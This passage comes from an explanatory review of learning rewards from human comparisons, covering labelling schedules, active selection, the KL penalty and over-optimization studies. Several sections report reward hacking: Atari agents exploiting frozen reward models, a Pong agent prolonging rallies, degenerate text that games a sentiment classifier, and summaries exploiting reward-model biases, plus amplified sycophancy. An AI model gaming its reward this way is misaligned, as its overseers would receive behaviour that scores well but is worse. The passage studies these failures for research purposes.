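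Mistakes can help recover the reward, because their frequency indicates how much two clips differ in reward. If people prefer clip 1 73% of the time, the formula implies a difference of 1, and if they prefer it 88% of the time, a difference of 2. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that comparisons whose mistakes follow this formula exactly are enough to recover the reward for everything that can happen in the task. Error-free comparisons never determine the reward's overall scale, and in some tasks they determine only the order of the rewards and which of them are zero.

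The proof requires unlimited data, so that every pair is compared often enough to measure these percentages, but Stiennon and colleagues collected only one answer for most pairs. The proof also allows comparisons between clips of different lengths. Comparing one step with an empty clip shows whether the step is better than nothing, which determines the constant. The robot and Atari studies never made such comparisons. Skalse and colleagues also warn that the sizes of rewards could not be recovered from many other patterns of mistakes.

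### Whether people judge by total reward

Knox and colleagues doubted that people judge clips by their total reward. In their example, one clip ends before a car speeding towards a brick wall hits it, while in another a car narrowly avoids a crash and only scrapes the wall. The scrape reduces the reward, so the first clip has the higher total, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

Their alternative is that people judge by *regret*, which measures how far the actions in a clip fall short of the best possible ones. When nothing depends on chance,

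regret = V(start) − (total reward + V(end))

where V is the reward that the best policy could still collect from a given situation. The clip that ends just before the crash has a very low V(end), so its regret is high. The choice formula stays the same, with negative regret in place of total reward.

To test the two ideas, Knox and colleagues taught people a game in which a delivery van drives around a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earns 50 dollars, hitting a sheep costs 50, and each move costs a small amount. After excluding people who had not understood the game, they had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. Since they knew the true rewards, they could calculate each clip's total reward and regret.

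Regret predicted people's choices modestly better than total reward did, with an average loss of 0.57 against 0.62, where guessing would give 0.69. On average, the regret formula gave people's actual choices a probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for total reward. People also tended to prefer the clip that left the van in a better position, even among pairs with the same difference in total reward.

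The researchers then used each formula to learn a reward from the comparisons. With about 180 comparisons or more, both formulas always led to nearly perfect driving. With 18 to 90, the regret formula succeeded more often. The test favored the total-reward formula, because the researchers had collected extra pairs specifically to help it. Without those pairs, it led to worse driving than choosing moves at random.

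If people judge by regret, a reward model trained to explain their choices by total reward learns how far each action falls short of the best one. The agent then treats this as an ordinary reward and adds it up over time. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the consequences.

It is unclear how much this affected the 2017 results, since the instruction to judge only visible events probably brought contractors' answers closer to total reward. The objection doesn't apply to summaries. Knox and colleagues show that the two formulas make the same predictions when the environment is deterministic and both clips start from the same situation and run to the end of the episode. Two finished summaries of the same post meet these conditions.

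### Whether near-identical summaries need a different formula

The text studies still assume that each text has a single score and that the difference between two scores determines how often people prefer one text to the other. Under this assumption, if people prefer summary A to B 73% of the time, and B to C 73% of the time, they must prefer A to C 88% of the time. This rule follows from an axiom that the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed in 1959.

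Critics soon pointed out that the standard formula probably fails for nearly identical options. These differ in only a few details, so people may choose the better one more consistently than the scores suggest. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) found this pattern on Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from anonymous chatbots. They measured it with k, which multiplies the difference between two scores, so k = 1 means the standard formula holds. For two versions of the same chatbot, k was 1.37.

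This problem could also affect reward models, because two summaries written by the same policy are often very similar. But it might not, because a reward model scores each text separately, while each chatbot on the Arena has one score across all questions.

Bakshi and colleagues therefore reanalysed the comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had released, including those used for evaluation. The data contained 177,467 comparisons of summaries from 81 sources, covering 21,462 posts and articles. They grouped the pairs by how closely the sources were related and estimated k for each group, using pairs of one human and one machine summary as the standard. They also allowed some sources to vary more in quality than others, since a large difference in quality could otherwise look like a high k.

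For two summaries from the same policy, k was 1.17, with a 95% interval of 1.08 to 1.24. But the estimate was only 1.02 in the training data, which matters most for the reward models, and 1.08 in the rest, and both of those intervals included 1. Among pairs of machine summaries, k was lower when the summaries were closer in meaning, the opposite of what the theory predicts. When the researchers tested their method on simulated data, its errors were about half the size of the effect they had found.

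Bakshi and colleagues call the result inconclusive. Even if k really is 1.17, the correction would be small, turning a predicted 73% into 76%.

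## Choosing which comparisons to collect, and when

An Atari agent that plays for 50 million steps produces two million clips of 25 steps, which can form about two trillion pairs. Labelers in the 2017 study judged 5,500 pairs per game, so the researchers had to choose which pairs to show them and when. Clever ways of choosing pairs have brought small and inconsistent gains, but collecting all the comparisons too early could ruin the result.

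### Three processes running at once

Christiano and colleagues ran three processes side by side:

1. The policy plays, and a learning algorithm adjusts it to increase the predicted reward.
2. A program picks pairs of clips from this play and sends them to people.
3. The reward model trains on the answers collected so far.

The first process sends clips to the second, the second sends answers to the third, and the third sends the updated reward model back to the first. No process waits for the others to finish.

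The reward changes while the agent is training on it. The researchers chose TRPO and A2C partly because similar algorithms had worked with changing rewards before. On the robot tasks, they also added a small bonus for varied actions. Without it, an agent might settle into one way of moving and explore too little to discover that another now earns more reward.

The first comparisons used to start the loop were of behavior from a randomly initialized policy. There were 500 on Atari, while on the robot tasks they made up a quarter of the total, or 175 out of 700. The Atari reward model trained on its first comparisons for 200 passes before the agent began to learn, because an agent that follows an untrained reward model might pick up a bad policy and never recover.

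In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues used a simpler arrangement that ran the processes one after another. The agent trained for 100,000 steps with the reward model fixed, a program picked clips from those steps for labelling, and the reward model then trained on the enlarged set of labelled clips. Each run repeated this cycle 500 times. When people gave the labels, they did so about every six hours, so new labels arrived only about once every 1.2 million steps.

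### A falling rate of labelling

After the first 500 comparisons, the Atari agents asked for new ones at a rate roughly proportional to

5 million / (T + 5 million)

where T is the number of steps so far. The rate is half its starting value after 5 million steps, a quarter after 15 million and a tenth after 45 million. Over a run of 50 million steps, about 29% of these later comparisons fall in the first tenth of training and only 4% in the last tenth. Ibarz and colleagues used the same formula. In their largest schedule, it works out at about 50 new comparisons per 100,000 steps at the beginning and about 5 at the end.

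The schedule has to make the reward model reasonably good from the start, or the agent will spend its early training learning the wrong thing. It also has to leave some comparisons for later, because the agent reaches parts of the game that a beginner never sees as it improves, and labelers can't judge that play for the reward model until it exists. On the robot tasks, the formula used 2 million instead of 5 million, so labeling slowed down sooner.

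As answers accumulate, old ones can also outweigh new ones. The 2017 Atari reward model therefore trained only on the latest 3,000 answers, so by the end of a run it no longer used any comparisons from the random policy. Ibarz and colleagues kept all the answers.

Contractors followed the schedule only approximately because they worked at uneven rates. If many answers arrive at once, they all describe the agent at one stage of its training. Christiano and colleagues suggest that these uneven rates are one reason human labels often did slightly worse than synthetic ones on Atari. They also attribute the irregular progress of one robot, Hopper, to a contractor who departed from the usual schedule.

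Whatever the schedule, the first comparisons can't convey much about what people want, because a random policy mostly flails about and its clips look much alike. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) describes a later remedy called PEBBLE, in which the agent practises reaching as many different situations as possible before any labeling, so that labelers have more varied clips to compare.

### Picking pairs by disagreement

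Some comparisons improve the reward model more than others. If the model already predicts a person's answer correctly and with confidence, collecting that answer changes the model very little. The 2017 system used its ensemble of three reward networks to look for more useful pairs. It drew ten times as many random pairs as it needed, had each network predict which clip a person would prefer, and sent people the pairs on which the three predictions varied most.

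Suppose the networks give these probabilities that a person will prefer clip 1:

| Pair | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Variance | Uncertainty of the average prediction (bits) | Expected information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.002 | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.107 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

The system would choose pair B. All three networks predict that clip 1 will win in pair A, so the answer will probably match their predictions. In pair B, any answer will contradict at least one network's prediction.

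Pair C shows how disagreement differs from plain uncertainty. The average prediction is 50% for both B and C, so a method that uses only the average can't distinguish them. But in pair C the networks agree that the two clips are about equally good, and a single answer would be close to random.

The last column gives the *information gain*, another measure of a question's value. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) explains that it is highest when the answer is uncertain overall but each candidate reward model predicts it with high confidence. Christiano and colleagues called their variance rule a crude approximation and wrote that the system would ideally ask the questions whose answers were expected to be most valuable.

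Christiano and colleagues used synthetic labels to compare two ways of choosing comparisons: picking those on which the reward predictors disagreed most, and picking at random. The results were mixed, and on some tasks the agent did worse when comparisons were chosen by disagreement. Ibarz and colleagues later found that choosing by disagreement had no benefit on Atari, so they went back to random choice.

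Neither study explains why the rule failed. It may have failed because three small networks with the same design, trained on overlapping samples of the same answers, tend to make the same mistakes. They would then agree on the pairs they all get wrong.

### Later tests of active selection

Choosing which data to label is called *active learning*, and researchers have continued to test it on comparisons. B-Pref is a benchmark of two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Programs make the comparisons, and some imitate human failings, such as making mistakes 10% of the time or giving the most weight to the end of a clip. Lee and colleagues used B-Pref to test several ways of choosing pairs on a four-legged robot, with ten runs per method. According to *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024), choosing by disagreement reliably produced the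 best policies in that comparison.

The rule performed better here than it did in 2017 and 2018. The B-Pref tasks may be easier for it, because the reward model receives measurements of the robot's body rather than screen images, and the rewards arrive at every step.

*LEMUR* (2026) found a smaller benefit on simulated control tasks. It chose the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times larger than needed, the same ratio as in 2017. The gain was modest, and random choice reached most of the achievable performance without the extra computation. The amount of behaviour each comparison covered mattered more than which clips it contained, which fits the 2017 finding that clips are much more informative than single frames.

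The evidence for language models is also mixed. In *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) used direct preference optimization (DPO), a later method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO still implies a score for each text, which depends on how much more likely the text has become since training began. Muldrew and colleagues selected the pairs whose texts differed most in score.

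This rule picks the pairs about which the model is most certain, which is nearly the opposite of the 2017 rule. It is meant to catch cases in which the model is confidently wrong, because these produce the largest corrections. The selected pairs did include many such cases.

The researchers tested this on models with about 800 million parameters, using GPT-4 as the labeler and judge and nine runs per method. One task was to continue film reviews in a positive way. After 256 comparisons, the model trained on selected pairs beat the original 82% of the time, compared with 76% for random pairs. After 768 comparisons, the figures were 90% and 88%. On Reddit summaries, 512 comparisons gave win rates against the human-written summaries of 60% for selected pairs and 56% for random pairs. With only the first 128 comparisons, the two methods did not clearly differ, as one would expect, because the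 model had not yet learned any preferences that could be wrong.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar rule on four newer models with up to 7 billion parameters. Its version first picked the prompts on which the model's output was least predictable, then the pairs with the largest score difference. This gave no consistent advantage over random choice, and each round of selection and training took about 20 times as long. The paper suggests that random selection is hard to improve on because answers sampled from the current model are already informative.

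Active selection did have one benefit in these tests. Training Gemma-2B, a small model, on randomly chosen comparisons to make it harmless lowered its average accuracy on general benchmarks by about 10 to 12 points, because some runs went badly wrong. With active selection, accuracy hardly changed. The difference was much smaller for stronger models.

Oh and colleagues tested only one selection method, and other AI models supplied all their labels. The extra computing time might matter less in a project that waits days for people to answer. But if random choice is this competitive, Ibarz and colleagues lost little by dropping the ensemble.

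### When all the labels come early

The timing of comparisons had a much clearer effect. In one experiment, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training instead of spreading them out. The Atari agents in this test had 5,000 synthetic labels, only slightly fewer than the 5,500 in the normal version.

The agents performed poorly. In Pong, a simple version of table tennis, a player scores by getting the ball past the opponent's paddle. Some of the agents playing it learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence over and over.

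A likely explanation is that the agent misses most balls early in training and rarely gets one past the opponent. Early clips would then show many lost points but few won ones, so the reward model could learn that missing is bad without learning that scoring is good. An agent could maximize this reward by returning every ball and prolonging the rally forever, without ever scoring.

The synthetic labels were all correct, but they covered only a beginner's play. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people generally need to give feedback throughout training, not just before it.

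### When the reward model stops learning

In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues tested whether the problem would disappear if the comparisons came from every stage of training. For each game, they froze the reward model from their most successful run and used it to train a new agent from scratch.

The new agent did not do significantly better in any of the nine games than agents whose reward model had learned alongside them, although starting with a fully trained reward model should have made its task easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, it did much worse. As training went on in these games, the predicted reward rose dramatically while the game score collapsed. The agent had found behaviour that the reward model scored highly but the game did not, a problem known as *reward hacking*.

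The reward model learns only from the situations that appear in the compared clips. Its scores for other situations are extrapolations, some too low and some too high. The learning algorithm maximizes predicted reward, so it tends to favor behavior that the reward model scores too high.

Suppose that familiar good play is worth 5 points, which the reward model predicts correctly, and that ten odd behaviours no clip has shown are each worth 0. The model's predictions for those ten range from −8 to 8. They may be right on average, but the agent will end up with the behaviour rated 8 and score 0. The better the agent is at finding high predicted rewards, the more reliably this happens.

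The earlier run's comparisons don't prevent this, because they cover only what the earlier agent did. A new agent starts with different random settings, explores differently, and can search a fixed reward model for errors throughout training.

Some of these exploits were possible because the predicted rewards were imprecisely timed. A label doesn't show which of a clip's 25 steps earned the points, and Ibarz and colleagues found that predicted rewards matched the game's rewards less closely over 25 steps than over 1,000. If a reward model gives a reward slightly before the agent picks up a treasure, for example, the agent could repeatedly approach the treasure and back away.

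Online collection tends to correct this kind of exploit. Once the agent uses a loophole often, clips of it turn up among the pairs and labelers mark them as worse. The reward model then gives the loophole a lower score, and the agent has to find something else. This can take a while, and the game score sometimes fell for a time as the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained mistakes.

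Ibarz and colleagues saw lasting reward hacking only when the reward model was frozen, and concluded that online feedback effectively prevents it in Atari games. However, most of their labels came from a program with access to the game score. A person has to recognize an exploit in a clip of less than two seconds, which could be harder if the behaviour looks like good play.

### Online collection for text

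A language model's texts can also drift away from the ones people compared. If people have compared only the original model's texts, the reward model may be unreliable on texts the policy writes later. Ziegler and colleagues therefore built an online system for the 2019 study and tested it against offline collection, in which people saw only the original model's texts.

In the online version, the policy wrote 2 million texts during training. Before it wrote text number n, the system wanted to have

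N₀ + (N − N₀) × (1 − (1 − n / 2,000,000)²)

labels, where N₀ is the number collected before training and N is the final total. This is another falling rate, with three quarters of the later labels due by the halfway point. If labelers fell behind, training paused. The system also kept at least 1,000 questions waiting for them, so that they never ran out of work. It retrained the reward model 19 times along the way, each time starting again from the original language model and going once through all the labels so far.

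Collecting labels online made little difference on the two style tasks, sentiment and descriptiveness. Ziegler and colleagues compared online and offline policies trained on 5,000 labels, using judgements from three labelers on each of 1,024 book passages. The policies split the sentiment judgements 50–50, and the online policy won 52% of the descriptiveness judgements. They suggest that the style tasks need very little data because pretrained language models can learn to recognize sentiment from very few examples.

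Online collection appeared to help with summarization, but the size of the benefit is uncertain, partly because the paper gives two figures. According to the introduction, labelers preferred the online policy's summaries of Reddit posts to the offline policy's 71% of the time, but the table of results gives 64%. The paper doesn't explain the difference. For news articles, the table gives 65%. The researchers noticed that the offline policy's summaries were often inaccurate.

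The gap in ROUGE, the word-overlap score, was about 3 points for news articles (28.7 against 25.6) and almost zero for Reddit posts (11.2 against 11.1). Ziegler and colleagues warn that even the larger gap may be mostly noise, because two training runs with the same settings can turn out quite differently, and repeating runs with human labelers was expensive.

The preference figures also call for caution. On Reddit posts, labelers preferred a policy trained on 30,000 labels to one trained on 60,000 by 60% to 40%. More labels presumably didn't make the policy worse, so chance differences between training runs can produce a gap of this size. The 64% preference for online collection isn't much larger, so it may also be due to chance.

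It is also unclear what the labelers were rewarding. They were the same workforce whose answers had trained the policy to copy sentences from the source. Their preference shows that the online policy suited them better, but not necessarily that it wrote better summaries.

### From online to batched collection

Online collection was difficult to run. Labelling, reward model training and policy training all had to work together in one distributed system, and a bug in any part could break the whole run. The researchers also found it hard to improve one part at a time. To debug the reward model, for instance, they often had to switch to offline training and then back.

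The worst problem was label quality, because the fast turnaround left Scale AI little time to catch poor answers. The researchers often noticed a drop in quality only after a training run had finished, sometimes long after.

Ziegler and colleagues had expected online collection to be crucial, so they used the same fast system for their offline experiments. Their comparison therefore leaves out one of the main advantages of collecting labels in advance, the time to check them. If careful checking improves the labels, offline collection might do better than these results suggest.

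Ziegler and colleagues proposed collecting comparisons in batches. People first compare texts from the original model, and the reward model trains on their answers. The policy then trains against this frozen reward model. People compare the trained policy's new texts, and the cycle repeats. Each batch can take as long as necessary, and researchers can work on the reward model and the policy separately. Ziegler and colleagues also pointed out that batches would suit active learning methods, which often choose many items at once.

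Stiennon and colleagues adopted batches in 2020. They call this "offline" collection, although they did gather new comparisons after training new policies. Each new reward model trained on all the answers so far. Adding up the paper's breakdown of its data gives four rounds:

| Reward model | Total comparisons | Main sources of the new summaries |
|---|---|---|
| First | 11,000 | Reddit users and an early supervised baseline |
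| Second | 42,000 | Newer supervised baselines, and the best of eight samples as scored by the first reward model |
| Third | 47,000 | A policy trained against the first reward model, and the best of 8 or 63 samples |
| Fourth | 65,000 | Policies trained against the third reward model, and the best of up to 512 samples |

About 63% of the comparisons involved only human-written summaries and ordinary samples from supervised baselines, while about 23% included a summary from a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The researchers had no systematic plan for which policies to sample from and did what seemed best at the time. They thought a simpler and more orderly procedure would probably give similar results.

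The closer agreement between labelers and researchers in 2020 can't be attributed entirely to batches, because the team also trained its labelers more thoroughly and the study had no online run for comparison. Batches also brought back the risk, which online collection had reduced, that the policy would drift away from the kinds of summaries people had compared. The reward model was now frozen throughout each policy's training, so Stiennon and colleagues needed another way to limit that drift.

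## Limiting how hard the policy is trained against the reward model

In the Atari experiments, new comparisons corrected most of the reward model errors that agents exploited, while some agents trained against a frozen reward model collapsed. The text studies added another safeguard, a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from its starting language model.

### How the policy learns

The robot and Atari agents of 2017 learned by policy-gradient methods, which Christiano and colleagues chose because these methods tolerate a changing reward. A2C, used for the Atari games, trains a second network to predict future reward and adjusts the policy using the difference between prediction and outcome. TRPO, used for the robots, also limits how far a single update can change the policy.

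Both text studies used PPO, which works like TRPO but is simpler to compute. It removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction in one update. In the 2019 study, the policy shared its parameters with the network that predicts future reward. Stiennon and colleagues used separate networks because early updates to a shared network could partly destroy what the language model had learned in pretraining.

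PPO limits how much the policy changes in each update, but not how much it changes in total. A policy in the 2019 study generated 2 million texts during training, in batches of 512 or 1,024, so small changes could add up to a large one.

### The KL penalty

Ziegler and colleagues therefore trained the policy on a modified reward:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

Here x is the post or passage, y is the text written for it, and r is the reward model's score. The current policy writes y with probability π(y|x), and the original language model writes it with probability ρ(y|x). The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy is ten times as likely as the original model to write a summary and β is 0.05, the penalty is 0.05 × log 10, or about 0.12. If the policy is less likely than the original model to write it, the summary gets a small bonus instead.

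The average of the logarithm over the policy's own texts is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and the original model, measured in nats. At 10 nats, a typical text from the policy is about 22,000 times as likely under the policy as under the original model. The style tasks used continuations of 24 tokens, so each token is on average about 1.5 times as likely.

A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the penalty splits into one term per token. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 textbook, describes the usual arrangement, in which the policy receives the reward model's score at the end of the text and part of the penalty at each token.

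The penalty keeps the policy near the kinds of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it discourages the policy from writing the same thing every time. In the style tasks, labelers judged only how happy or descriptive a continuation was, so Ziegler and colleagues also relied on the penalty to keep it coherent and on topic.

### The best policy under the penalty

The penalty determines what a perfectly trained policy would look like. Suppose one text has a higher modified reward R than another. Moving a little probability from the second text to the first then raises the average. At the optimum no such move can help, so R must equal the same constant c for every text:

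r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)) = c

Solving for π gives

π(y|x) = ρ(y|x) exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best policy is the original model with every text reweighted by exp(r/β).

Suppose the original model writes one of three summaries for a post: an ordinary one, a good one, or a strange one that it writes once in a million times and that the reward model badly overrates. The last three columns show the best policy for three values of β.

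| Summary | Original probability | Score | β = 0.35 | β = 0.10 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 0 | 84% | 55% | 6% |
| Good | 10% | 0.2 | 16% | 45% | 36% |
| Odd | 0.0001% | 0.8 | 0.001% | 0.2% | 58% |

At β = 0.05, the good summary's weight is multiplied by exp(4), or about 55, and the odd summary's by exp(0.8 / 0.05), or about 8.9 million, which more than offsets its rarity. As the penalty weakens, the good summary becomes more likely at first, but then most of the probability shifts to the odd one.

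*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) works through a similar case, in which the overrated output makes up 2% of the original samples. Because this output is so rare, the reward model's scores still correlate with quality on ordinary samples, so testing the reward model on those samples could miss the problem.

If scores are either 0 or 1, the best policy can make a text at most exp(1/β) times as likely as before, according to *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026). For β = 0.05 that is about 485 million, so the penalty still allows very large increases in probability. This limit depends on the scale of the scores, because doubling every score has the same effect on the best policy as halving β.

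Training can stop well short of this optimum. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimal policy for a small model by sampling many texts and reweighting them. After training on 2 million texts, the policy's reward was still clearly lower than the best possible at the same KL, though longer training closed most of the gap.

### Training without the penalty

Ziegler and colleagues tested what the penalty prevents by removing it in an experiment where the reward came from a classifier trained on Amazon reviews, which scored how positive a continuation was. For every passage, the policy produced almost the same string of words, beginning "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The classifier rated such texts 99.97% likely to be positive.

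The researchers then tried rewarding the policy for variety rather than for staying close to the original model. The texts varied slightly more but were still gibberish, full of "instantly" and "Love this ride". There are far more ways to write nonsense than to write meaningful sentences, so rewarding variety alone doesn't keep a policy near natural language.

### Holding the policy at a chosen distance

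Two runs with the same β could end up at quite different KLs, which made them hard to compare. For the style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues therefore chose a target KL and let the program adjust β during training:

error = (KL − target) / target, limited to the range from −0.2 to 0.2

new β = β × (1 + 0.1 × error)

Suppose the target is 6 nats and the policy has reached 9. The error is 0.5, which the limit cuts to 0.2, so β rises by 2%. If the policy stays at 9 nats, β doubles after about 35 adjustments. The targets were 6 nats for descriptiveness and 10 for sentiment. For summaries, the researchers kept β fixed at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

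### The sign-flip bug

One night in 2019, a coding error trained a policy to write the worst text it could. While reorganizing their code, Ziegler and colleagues had introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. On its own, this would usually have produced incoherent text. But the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, and the resulting policy pursued negative sentiment while staying close to natural language. (The paper doesn't give the faulty formula. The two reversals must have combined so that the penalty still worked, since a penalty with the wrong sign would have rewarded gibberish.)

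The instructions for the sentiment task told labelers to rate sexually explicit or offensive text as strongly negative, even if it was cheerful. With the reward reversed, such text earned the highest reward. The policy soon produced only sexually explicit continuations, even for innocent passages. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They suggested letting any labeler stop a run that is going wrong, as Toyota's Andon cord lets any worker stop the production line.

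The penalty worked as designed here, which made the result worse. Keeping the policy close to natural language rules out gibberish, but fluent text can still be awful, and the reward still determines which fluent text the policy is trained to produce.

### Over-optimization in the 2020 study

Stiennon and colleagues trained their two main policies with β = 0.05, and these ended up at a KL of 18 nats (the smaller model) and 14 nats (the larger) from their supervised baselines. The KL was very sensitive to β. Three small policies trained against a reward model from the third of the four labelling rounds ended up 3.8 nats away with β = 0.10, 9.4 with 0.07 and 19 with 0.05.

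The researchers then tested how far they could optimize a policy before this third-round reward model stopped being useful. They trained policies against it with a wide range of penalties, and labelers compared the resulting summaries with the ones Reddit users had written.

Light optimization improved the summaries, but as optimization increased, labelers' preference for them fell further below what the reward model predicted. Eventually the reward model became anti-correlated with human preference, so higher scores went with worse summaries.

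Some of the worst summaries came from a policy 250 nats from its baseline. For a post by a 28-year-old man in San Jose who wants to learn gymnastics, its summary described a "28yo dude" who "stubbornly postponees" the hobby. Its summaries of other posts contained the same odd phrases and complaints that something was "negatively effecting" progress, and they ended with pleas for help. They still conveyed roughly what each post was about, unlike the gibberish of 2019.

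Biases found in tests of the final reward models may explain some of this. The smaller model preferred a good summary with "What should I do?" added over the same summary without it about 66% of the time, even for posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. It also seemed to favour longer summaries, since when people improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the new version 76% of the time and the reward model only 64%. Each bias is mild on ordinary summaries, but a policy can exploit it by writing summaries much more extreme than any in the comparisons.

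The reward model's score keeps rising after quality has begun to fall, so it can't be used to decide when to stop training. Finding where quality peaked required new human judgements of the trained policies.

### Picking the best of many samples

Stiennon and colleagues also tried a way to optimize against a reward model without training the policy. In *best-of-N*, the supervised baseline writes N summaries, the reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring one is the output. The KL from the baseline is

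log N − (N − 1) / N

which is 1.2 nats for N = 8 and 5.2 for N = 512. It grows slowly, so even choosing from 2,048 summaries amounts to only 6.6 nats.

Best-of-N can use any measure of quality to pick a summary, which makes it a convenient way to compare measures. The researchers used it with three reward models and the word-overlap score ROUGE, with N up to 2,048, and had labelers judge the selected summaries. With ROUGE, quality peaked at a smaller N and at a substantially lower level than with any of the reward models, and it also appeared to decline much faster.

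Over-optimization also happens with hand-written formulas such as ROUGE. On this task, the learned reward could be optimized considerably further than ROUGE before it failed.

Labelers rated best-of-N summaries and summaries from PPO-trained policies about equally good when their average scores were the same, although the PPO policies were further from the baseline in KL. The drawback of best-of-N is that the model has to write N summaries for each one requested.

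### A formula for the rise and fall

Tracing such curves with human labelers is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the labelers with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model from the InstructGPT project. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of them, and tested those models on the rest. They then optimized against the smaller models and graded the results with the gold model.

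With d as the square root of the KL, two simple formulas fitted the gold score:

best-of-N: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. (The paper calls them α and β, but this β is unrelated to the penalty.) Best-of-N peaks at d = a / 2b. If a is 1 and b is 0.2, for example, the peak is at d = 2.5, which is a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, and the whole gain is gone by 25 nats. Reinforcement learning peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

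In reinforcement learning, as the reward model grew, the coefficient a stayed about the same and b shrank, so the gold score reached a higher peak, at a higher KL. A larger policy gained less from training than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

Gao and colleagues attribute the two terms to different kinds of error. Suppose the reward model's score is the true quality plus random noise. Optimization then partly selects texts whose noise happens to be high, and if noise and quality vary by the same amount, only half of any rise in the score reflects better quality. Normally distributed noise would never make quality fall, however, so it cannot explain the decline. They think the decline happens mainly because the policy reaches texts unlike those in the comparisons, where the reward model's rules of thumb no longer hold.

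Gao and colleagues found that training with a KL penalty raised the reward model score at a given KL but did not improve the gold score. The penalty only made the policy settle sooner, much as stopping the training early would. They warn that this result could depend heavily on their training settings. If it holds more widely, the penalty limits the damage from overoptimization but doesn't make better use of the reward model.

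Renewing the reward model looks more promising. If the constants stay the same and the distances add up, splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds b × d × log k to the final gold score, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. This supports the batched collection of 2020, though it is a calculation from the formula, not an experiment. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also reports that retraining on new feedback slows over-optimization, with smaller gains each time.

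### More comparisons allow more optimization

Gao and colleagues found that reward models of every size were barely better than guessing when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Beyond that, more comparisons gave higher gold scores and less over-optimization. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but repeating the same ones four times made no difference. They found no simple formula for how the number of comparisons affected the results. The threshold is specific to their setting, which covered a broad range of written instructions; the robots of 2017 learned from 700 comparisons.

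Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed a formula for the number of comparisons. If M is that number and K the allowed KL, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

If the quality of possible responses follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best of n random responses beats the average by about σ√(2 log n). M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, so no method's expected gain from them can exceed that of finding the best of those responses. A policy K nats away can gain at most σ√(2K), by a separate argument.

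Whichever limit is lower determines the outcome, so the allowed KL divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Doubling the comparisons should raise it by only about 0.7 nats.

Aouad and colleagues tested this by having a 70-billion-parameter reward model, instead of people, label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest reward model, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, compared with 80% for √M and 57% for M. Because log M explained almost as much, at 99.0%, the exact formula is less certain than the finding that the gain grows slowly. The pattern held when they added noise that changed a third of the labels.

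However, they chose or reweighted samples from a fixed model instead of training policies, and they have not yet tested the formula with human labels.

### Later evidence on the penalty

Over-optimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4 as the judge. The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning also fitted their results, although a quadratic curve in d fitted about as well.

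The penalty may work better if it changes during training. In summarization experiments, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that lowering β in stages worked notably better than keeping it constant. Resetting the reference model during training, so that the penalty measured the distance from a more recent policy, worked better still.

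*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points to later large training runs for reasoning that succeeded without the penalty, but these used rewards computed by fixed rules rather than predictions of human judgement. The paper also argues that if the reward is wrong, a policy trained with the penalty still maximizes the wrong thing, only over a smaller set of options. Improving the reward would address the cause more directly.

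The penalty also doesn't help when labelers themselves favour the wrong thing. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that if an unwanted trait is more common among a model's high-scoring answers, stronger optimization makes it more common overall, whether through a smaller β or a larger N. Experiments with gold reward models can't detect this failure because their labels are correct by definition. The copying in 2019 fits this pattern because the original model already copied sentences occasionally, and training made copying the policy's main strategy.

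## Results on simulated robots and Atari games in 2017

Christiano and colleagues tested their method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games, and then taught agents three behaviours that had no score. On the robot tasks, agents trained on 700 comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. On Atari, they matched agents trained on the true reward in some games and fell far short in others.

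### How the researchers compared agents

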